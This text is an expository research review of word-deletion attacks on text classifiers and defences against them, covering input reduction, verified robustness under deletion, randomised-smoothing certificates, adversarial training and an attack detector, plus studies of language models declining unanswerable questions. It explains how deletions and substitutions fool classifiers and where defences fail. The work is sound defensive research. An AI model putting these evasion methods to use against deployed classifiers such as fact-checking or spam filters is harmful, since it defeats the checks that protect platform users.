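Negation is the most worrying case. "The vaccine does cause infertility" is good English, so a reader would restore the "not" only if the claim seemed unlikely enough. But P(S_i) is the probability that someone would *mean* the sentence, not the probability that it is true, and a well-informed reader knows that people post this claim even though it is false. If the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the negated version and the chance of losing "not" is 1 in 100, the odds that a "not" was lost are only 1 to 5. On a platform full of false claims, readers should take the sentence literally even more often, as Gibson's participants did when they saw more absurd sentences. In a thread full of typing errors, they might restore the "not" more often.

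### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied how many words can be removed from a text before a model's prediction changes. They introduced input reduction, the method that others later used to attack classifiers. It scores each word by leave-one-out importance, removes the *least* important one, recalculates the scores, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words ought to be those that justify the prediction.

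To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the model's gradients, which led to the same removals as testing every word. They also used beam search with a width of five to find the shortest possible result. They tried the method on three tasks:

- SQuAD, where the model answers a question by selecting a stretch of a paragraph
- SNLI, where it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither
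- VQA, where it answers a question about an image.

They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or image intact.

According to one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table shows versions of a question about the Broncos, and the model answered "Stanford University" to all of them. The model gives separate probabilities for where its answer begins and where it ends.

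| Question | Confidence in the beginning | Confidence in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
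| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"Broncos" was the first word deleted from the question, because the model treated it as the least important. Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, and "San Jose State" would be an equally good answer. Yet the model's confidence barely changed until "Where" was deleted, and even then its answer stayed the same.

Reducing "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" raised the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91. Such short inputs were not unusual. Reduced questions averaged 2.3 words on both SQuAD and VQA, and reduced sentences averaged 1.5 words on SNLI.

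The method stops deleting words before the model's answer changes, so the finding is how little text the models needed to keep the same answer and how confident they remained. To check whether those few words could justify an answer, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had got right. They gave the full versions to one group of crowdworkers and the reduced versions to another. They also asked people to choose the better text between each reduced version and one of the same length made by deleting random words.

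| Task | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, reduced text | Preferred the reduced text to the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

People's scores fell sharply on most of the tasks, and they clearly preferred the reduced texts to random fragments only on VQA. Accuracy barely fell for SNLI pairs whose correct label was "neither", probably because "neither" is also a natural answer when a sentence has lost most of its content.

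Sometimes the original answer is wrong for the reduced text. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the second, "Two man is dancing on the street", contradicts it. Reduction cut the second sentence to "dancing". The model still labeled the pair a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, although the first sentence does describe people dancing.

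### Why the models stayed confident

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a probability close to 1. Nearly all the training examples have a correct label, so the model never learns to spread its probability evenly when a text doesn't support any answer.

Training for too long can make overconfidence worse, so the paper also tested versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training. These earlier versions gave similar results, which suggests that stopping training sooner would not solve the problem.

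Spurious cues are another explanation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to answer many SNLI items from the second sentence alone, because of patterns in how people wrote those sentences. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI texts to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance with three labels. This agreement suggests that the two models had learned some of the same cues from the data, though Feng and colleagues don't regard such flaws in the data as the main cause.

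They also found that removing one word can abruptly change the importance of another. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed. An attack that ranks the words only once may therefore be using an outdated ranking by its second deletion.

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, caution that tests on such fragments can mislead us about how a model handles complete texts. The model's answer to "did" doesn't prove that it ignored the other words when it had the full question, but it does show that we can't rely on the model's confidence to tell us when a text has become meaningless.

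### Training a model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the possible answers. With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10. The training maximised

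the sum of log f(y | x) over normal examples + λ × the sum of H over reduced examples,

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y for the text x, and λ sets the weight of the second goal.

| Task | Model's accuracy on full texts, before → after | Average reduced length in words, before → after | People's accuracy on reduced texts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
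| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 27.66 → 32.37 (follows) |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 |

The models now needed more words to keep their answers, and they lost almost no accuracy. The question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", which a person can still understand, and the model's confidence fell to 0.52. But the remedy was only partial. People still scored 29 points lower on the new reduced SQuAD questions than on the full ones, and on the SNLI pairs whose second sentence follows from the first, they did no better than guessing among three labels.

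A model might also meet this training goal by learning to give short texts low confidence. To test whether shortness alone explained the benefit, Feng and colleagues trained other models on equally short texts made by deleting random words. This training didn't make the reduced texts longer, so the benefit depended on which words were missing.

### Do language models still answer without the evidence?

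Modern language models can answer "I don't know", which the older classifiers could not. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested how well models use this option. They gave models 300 claims, each with a packet of evidence, and four possible verdicts, including "not enough information". In a second condition, they removed all the evidence that human fact-checkers had collected for each claim and left only passages about other claims on related topics. The packet stayed the same size, so its length did not reveal that evidence was missing.

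They ran this second condition with two sizes of the Qwen 3.5 model and with two procedures in which several model calls check each other. With the real evidence, these four set-ups reached a definite verdict on 146 to 203 of the 300 claims. Without it, they still did so on 7% to 14%. Not all of those verdicts were mistakes, because a model may know the answer from its training, and a passage about another claim may happen to be relevant. Even so, these models withheld judgement far more often than Feng's results would suggest.

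Caution also led the larger model to make errors. When given the real evidence, it labelled 151 claims "not enough information", although that was the correct verdict for only 45. It correctly identified 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the smaller model.

Models are much worse at declining unanswerable questions when nobody reminds them that they may decline. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made questions about images and documents unanswerable, for example by covering a crucial part of an image or introducing a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable science and engineering questions, and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the prompt spelled out consequences for wrong answers, these rates rose to 41.7% and 37.2%. Adding a second agent that could overrule the first raised Claude's rate to 82.9% even without that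 warning, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

Both models date from 2025, and most of the changes were much larger than the deletion of one word. The models were more likely to decline to answer when evidence was absent than when it was damaged or contradictory, and a sentence missing one word is arguably closer to damaged evidence.

Models have difficulty noticing deletions even when they are given the original text. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. They showed 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 69.6%. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line.

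When Fu and colleagues instead inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into the poems, the three models they tested found almost all of them. The comparison is a little unfair, since such lines stand out in an old poem. Putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores on the original task by 35.7% on average, which is a better clue to the cause. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each part of a text to the others, has nothing to attend to where a line is missing. If so, deleting a word affects a language model very differently from masking it.

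Someone checking a real text can't add such placeholders without already knowing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes this point about models that review AI-written clinical notes. These models can quote a wrong dose from a note, but they have no text to quote for an omission. A panel checked the errors the models reported and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions.

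Training helps here too. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) trained small add-ons that make a language model decline to answer when compression software has removed the evidence from its input. In one test, the model saw either the half of the input that the software rated most important or the half it rated least important. It answered from the important half and declined with the other, although both were the same length. With one of the add-ons, it declined on all 22 examples that lacked the important half. The test was small, but it shows more directly than Feng's that the model wasn't reacting only to length.

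### Two opposite errors from one cue

Deleting words can expose two opposite faults in a classifier. The classifier may change its decision although the meaning survives, or keep its decision after the meaning has gone, which is usually called under-sensitivity. Both faults can come from the same spurious cue. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up word weights, deleting "overall" from a mildly favourable film review wrongly turned the decision negative. Deleting everything *except* "overall" leaves a sum of +0.5, so the classifier classifies that single word as positive, with a higher score than the complete review's +0.3.

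Making a model less sensitive to harmless deletions can worsen its overconfidence when important words are missing. Feng and colleagues contrast their method with adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data to make a model less sensitive to small changes. If those texts have lost words but always keep their original labels, the model learns to ignore the loss of "overall", but it may also learn to stay confident when "good", the only praise in the review, is missing.

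## Should a classifier keep its decision when words are deleted?

A classifier should keep its decision if the remaining words still justify it, but nobody can write that condition as a formula. Researchers have instead proved guarantees for two simpler rules. One requires the decision to stay the same when an attacker deletes at most a few words. The other requires that the classifier's confidence never rise, however many words the attacker deletes.

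A classifier can obey both rules by keeping its decision while its confidence falls. For example, deletions might lower an email's spam probability from 0.95 to 0.80 and then to 0.60, with the email still classified as spam. But training a classifier to follow one rule works against the other, and each rule is wrong for some texts.

### Confidence that never rises

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, proposed the rule about confidence as a remedy for under-sensitivity, the fault that Feng and colleagues exposed with input reduction. If the model predicts class y for a text x, the rule is

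P(y | x′) ≤ P(y | x)

for every text x′ made by deleting words from x.

They tested it mainly on SNLI, the earlier task about whether one sentence follows from another, and deleted words only from the first sentence. In one pair, the first sentence is "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the second is "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". The model was 86.4% confident that the second follows, and deleting words from the first raised this to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test pairs, deleting at least 78% of the first sentence's words did not lower the model's confidence.

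The rule deliberately doesn't specify how far confidence should fall, because losing "not" may matter much more than losing a stop word. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge one exception, that deleting a word like "somewhat" can reasonably raise confidence, but they consider such words very rare in their data.

A more common exception is the label "neither". An empty first sentence gives no reason to accept or reject the second, so a model should often become more confident in "neither" as words disappear. The rule also fails for mixed reviews. Deleting "dull" from "Overall the plot is dull but the acting is good" removes the only criticism, so the model should become more confident that the review is positive.

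### Checking every deletion at once

Welbl and colleagues used interval bound propagation to avoid trying every shortened version of a sentence. This method replaces each number the network computes with a range that contains its value for every possible deletion.

In the earlier classifier that adds up word weights, for example, each word contributes its weight if it is present and 0 if it is not. The contribution therefore ranges from 0 to 0.5 for "overall", −2.0 to 0 for "dull" and 0 to 1.8 for "good". Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of −2.0 to 2.3 for the whole review. The review fails the check because the upper end, 2.3, is above the complete review's score of 0.3. If the upper end had been 0.3 or less, this one calculation would have proved the rule for every combination of deletions.

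Welbl and colleagues applied the method to a more complicated network that compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other. Deleting a word removes its contribution and increases the attention weights of the remaining words, because the weights must still add up to one. They calculated the exact effect of each single deletion and took the smallest and largest values. They then extended these ranges to several deletions and passed them through the remaining layers. A sentence pair passes if the top of the final range is no higher than the original probability.

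The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose two units in a network always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. A pair can therefore fail the check without breaking the rule. The ranges also widen with each layer, which is one reason Welbl and colleagues expect BERT to be hard to verify.

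The table gives their results on SNLI as percentages of all test pairs. The last two columns count only pairs that the model also labelled correctly.

| Training method | Accuracy | Verified by interval bounds | No violation found by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Entropy, as in Feng and colleagues | 77.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial, with beam search | 76.1 | 5.5 | 23.8 |
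| Interval bounds | 75.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 |

Training with interval bounds penalises the model when the upper bound for the correct label exceeds the original probability. This raised the verified share from 2.8% to 18.4% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. On MNLI, a similar dataset with longer first sentences, it raised the share from 7.8% to 17.4%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%, too large a drop to justify the gain.

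These figures understate how well adversarial training works. This method searches for the deletions that raise confidence most and penalises the model for them. For first sentences of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion. The adversarially trained model was correct and obeyed the rule on 31.9% of these pairs, compared with 20.7% for the model trained with interval bounds. But interval bounds could verify only 5.1% for the adversarially trained model.

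### Certificates from random deletion

Randomised smoothing can prove that a decision will stay the same. The system makes many copies of a text, deletes each word from each copy with probability p, classifies the shortened copies and outputs the most common class. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) used this method with RoBERTa as the base classifier, which labels the individual copies.

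Let P be the share of copies of the original text that the base classifier assigns to class A. An attacker then deletes r words, and Q is the share of copies of the attacked text that the classifier assigns to class A. We want a lower bound on Q.

1. The random deletion removes all r of the attacker's words from a copy of the original with probability pʳ.
2. The copies in which this happens have the same distribution as copies of the attacked text, so class A wins a share Q of them.
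3. Class A wins at most all of the other copies, which make up a share 1 − pʳ.

Therefore P ≤ pʳQ + (1 − pʳ), which rearranges to

Q ≥ (P − 1 + pʳ) / pʳ.

Class A keeps its majority if the right-hand side is above 1/2, or pʳ > 2(1 − P). With P = 0.95 and p = 0.9, this becomes 0.9ʳ > 0.1, which holds for up to 21 deletions. The lower limit for Q is 0.54 at 21 deletions and 0.49 at 22. The proof applies to any base classifier and any choice of deleted words.

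The drawback is that the base classifier receives only about a tenth of the words, or roughly 5 from a fact-checking text of average length. This makes the method unusable for very short texts. With p = 0.9, 53% of the copies of "The vaccine does not cause infertility" would be empty.

P also has to be estimated, because a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible copies. Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 random copies to choose the class and 4,000 more to estimate P, then used a cautious lower limit for P. If the classifier assigns 3,800 of the 4,000 copies to class A, that limit is about 0.944, and the certificate covers 20 deletions instead of 21. The certificate holds with 95% confidence. Certifying a text took 2 to 6 seconds on average on a powerful graphics processor, depending on the dataset.

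The figure of 21 applies when the system can measure P on the original, but a platform usually receives only the attacked text and must work out whether the original, with up to r more words, would have received the same decision. Random deletion removes all the extra words from a copy of the original with probability pʳ, so class A's share on the original is at least pʳ × P, where P is now measured on the attacked text. With the same numbers, this bound stays above 1/2 for only up to 6 deletions.

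If the attacker can also insert and replace words, the limit falls to 5 edits. Replacement is the hardest edit to certify against, because a copy that contains the new word may be unlike any copy of the original. Deletion is easier because every copy of a shortened text is also a possible copy of the original.

### Which edits the certificates cover

*RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method and derived separate limits for different combinations of insertion, deletion and replacement. It dealt with two classes and was applied to malware detection. CERT-ED extended the method to text and to any number of classes. The certificate also covers insertions, even though the copies only lose words, because random deletion can remove an inserted word.

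Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly and can certify up to a given number of edits. The CERT-ED paper shows it only in plots, but other numbers in the paper imply a minimum. On AG-News, a collection of short news items, at least half of the texts had a certificate for two or more edits, and the classifier mislabeled 6.7% of all texts, so certified accuracy at two edits was at least 43%. The same calculation gives at least 48% at six edits on SpamAssassin, a collection of emails.

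| Method | Edits covered | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-CRS | Word deletion, insertion, reordering and synonym substitution, as changes to vectors and positions | Statistical | 81.7% certified accuracy, averaged over five attacks |
| RS-Del | Insertion, deletion and replacement, with two classes | Statistical | Applied to malware, not text |
| CERT-ED | Insertion, deletion and replacement of words | Statistical | At least 43% certified accuracy for two edits on AG-News |
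| LipsLev | Insertion, deletion and replacement of characters | Certain | 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two on AG-News |
| AdaptDel | As CERT-ED | Statistical | Average limit of 6.3 edits on SpamAssassin, against 5.0 for CERT-ED |

The 81.7% for Text-CRS, the framework of Zhang and colleagues, isn't comparable with the others and isn't a result for deletion alone. Huang and colleagues argue that its deletion certificate covers no deletions in texts of more than two words. Deleting the first of n words moves each of the other n − 1 words forward one place and moves the empty slot back n − 1 places. The total movement is 2(n − 1) places, but Text-CRS can certify at most n. The argument assumes that the text fills the classifier's fixed length. If a short text has plenty of padding after it, fewer words move, and a certificate could still cover some deletions.

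*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method that calculates the most that one character edit can change the margin between two classes. If the margin is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can change the decision. The method needs only a single run of the classifier and no sampling, but it works only for convolutional networks. It also offers almost no protection against word deletion. A guarantee for two edits covers only the deletion of one-letter words such as "a" along with a space, whereas deleting "not" and a space takes four edits.

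CERT-ED's fixed p also limits how many edits it can certify. For edits of any kind, CERT-ED can't certify more than 6 when p = 0.9, even with a unanimous vote, because pʳ must stay above 1/2. With p = 0.95 the limit rises to 13, but short texts would have few words left. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises p for longer texts. With its settings for film reviews, the base classifier receives about 23 words on average from any review of above-average length. Varying p makes the proof harder, because an attacker who changes a text's length also changes p.

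A further version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of remaining words separately for each range of lengths. On SpamAssassin, it raised the average limit to 12.4 edits, while accuracy fell from CERT-ED's 97.8% to 96.9%. The gain on film reviews was much smaller, from 2.4 edits to 2.8. (The paper's main table of these results has the wrong names for the two datasets, but another table makes clear which is which.)

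### A certificate counts edits, not meaning

A certificate that a classifier's decision will stay the same after even one deletion can guarantee a mistake. If it covers "The vaccine does not cause infertility", the classifier must give the same verdict after "not" is deleted. The two claims are opposites, so one of the verdicts is wrong, however the classifier was trained.

Random deletion also makes negation very hard to use. With p = 0.9, "not" and "cause" both survive in only 1% of the copies. A fact-checking classifier could still get a large certificate for a longer post containing this claim, but its votes would have to depend mostly on other cues, such as the topic or writing style. The two rules conflict most here. Smoothing trains the base classifier to give the original label to texts that have lost most of their words, which encourages under-sensitivity.

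For a text of 21 words or fewer, a certificate for 21 deletions also covers deleting every word. The classifier gives the empty text only one label, so a text this short can have the certificate only if it has that same label.

The accuracy lost through smoothing gives some idea of which tasks can tolerate missing words. The table shows CERT-ED's results at the value of p the paper highlights for each dataset.

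| Dataset | Task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | News topic | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN | Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews | Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about equally long, but smoothing lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on the reviews and only 0.2 on the emails. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more likely to depend on a single word, such as "not". When they raised p to 0.99, which leaves about two words per text, the classifier still labelled 84% of the emails correctly, compared with 68% of the reviews. None of the five tasks requires checking an individual claim, where one word matters most.

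They reply that the objection about meaning applies to some tasks more than others. Sentiment can depend on one adjective, they write, while fake-news detection usually relies on features of the whole text. This is a good defence for spam filters and for classifiers that judge the source or style of a long article, where deleting six words will rarely change the correct label, but it doesn't help with checking claims.

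A small certificate, covering perhaps 2 edits in a review of 231 words, limits how much of the text can change, but the meaning can still change because deleting "not" is a single edit. A smaller certificate also gives less protection, since an attacker can make more edits. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues accept that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning.

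One could also protect certain words from deletion. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention earlier verification methods that allow only stop words to be deleted. This rule protects most content words, but common stop-word lists include "not" and "no", so it would need an exception for negations.

Random deletion could make a similar exception by never deleting protected words from the copies. The derivation above would still hold for any attack that leaves those words alone. The base classifier would receive every "not", though at p = 0.9 it would receive the verb next to it in only a tenth of the copies. CERT-ED and AdaptDel don't include this option.

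### Does training on substitutions help?

Most published attacks replace words, so it matters whether adversarial training on replacements also protects against deletion. Huang and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 that found such training usually works well against the attack used in training but less well against others.

The additive classifier suggests why. "Overall" had a weight of +0.5, and its two synonyms had slightly lower weights. Training on reviews in which a synonym replaces "overall" might bring all three weights to +0.4. Swapping the words would then have no effect, but deleting "overall" would still change the sum from +0.2 to −0.2 and flip the decision. The training would help against deletion only if it pushed the weights towards 0.

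The RoBERTa classifier in the 2024 competition had this kind of training, and BeamAttack still fooled it almost every time. But BeamAttack mostly replaces words, so this is weak evidence about deletion.

The AdaptDel paper tested a related defence called FreeLB, which adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training. The table shows accuracy on 200 film reviews before and after two attacks.

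| Defence | Before → after TextFooler | Before → after CLARE |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 94.0% → 10.0% | 94.0% → 73.5% |
| CERT-ED | 88.0% → 53.0% | 88.0% → 67.5% |
| AdaptDel | 86.0% → 48.5% | 89.0% → 66.5% |

FreeLB did far worse than random deletion against TextFooler's synonym swaps and slightly better against CLARE, whose merges sometimes delete a word. CLARE tries many changes, so the limit of 3,000 queries per text may have stopped many of its attacks early. None of the five attacks in the test works by deletion alone, so we still don't know how well FreeLB resists deletion.

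### Can a detector find a word that isn't there?

A platform could also check for signs of an attack before trusting the classifier's decision. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhu from the author of the original BeamAttack) does this with ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise which words in a text are replacements. *RTD-Guard* masks the five most suspicious tokens and flags the text as an attack if the victim classifier's confidence in its decision changes by more than about 0.3.

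The detector caught 96% to 100% of attacked texts across three datasets and four substitution attacks when it was set to flag 10% of ordinary texts. That false-alarm rate would be a problem on a real platform, because if 10 posts in 1,000 were attacks, the detector would flag about 99 harmless posts as well as the attacks it caught.

Zhu and colleagues did not test any attack that deletes words. Their detector scores each token in the text, and a deleted word leaves no token to score. It might still detect the deletion if the neighbouring words no longer fit together, as in "an 2 hours". Zhu and colleagues also argue that attacked texts usually lie just past the point where the decision changes, so masking almost any influential word might shift the classifier's confidence enough to reveal a deletion attack.

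That would still require the detector to mask the right words. Zhu and colleagues say the least natural-looking tokens in ordinary sentences are typically names, rare terms and connecting words, not the words that carry the main meaning. ELECTRA would probably also rate the words in a sentence as natural if the sentence is still fluent after losing a word. In "The vaccine does cause infertility", for example, every remaining word fits its context.
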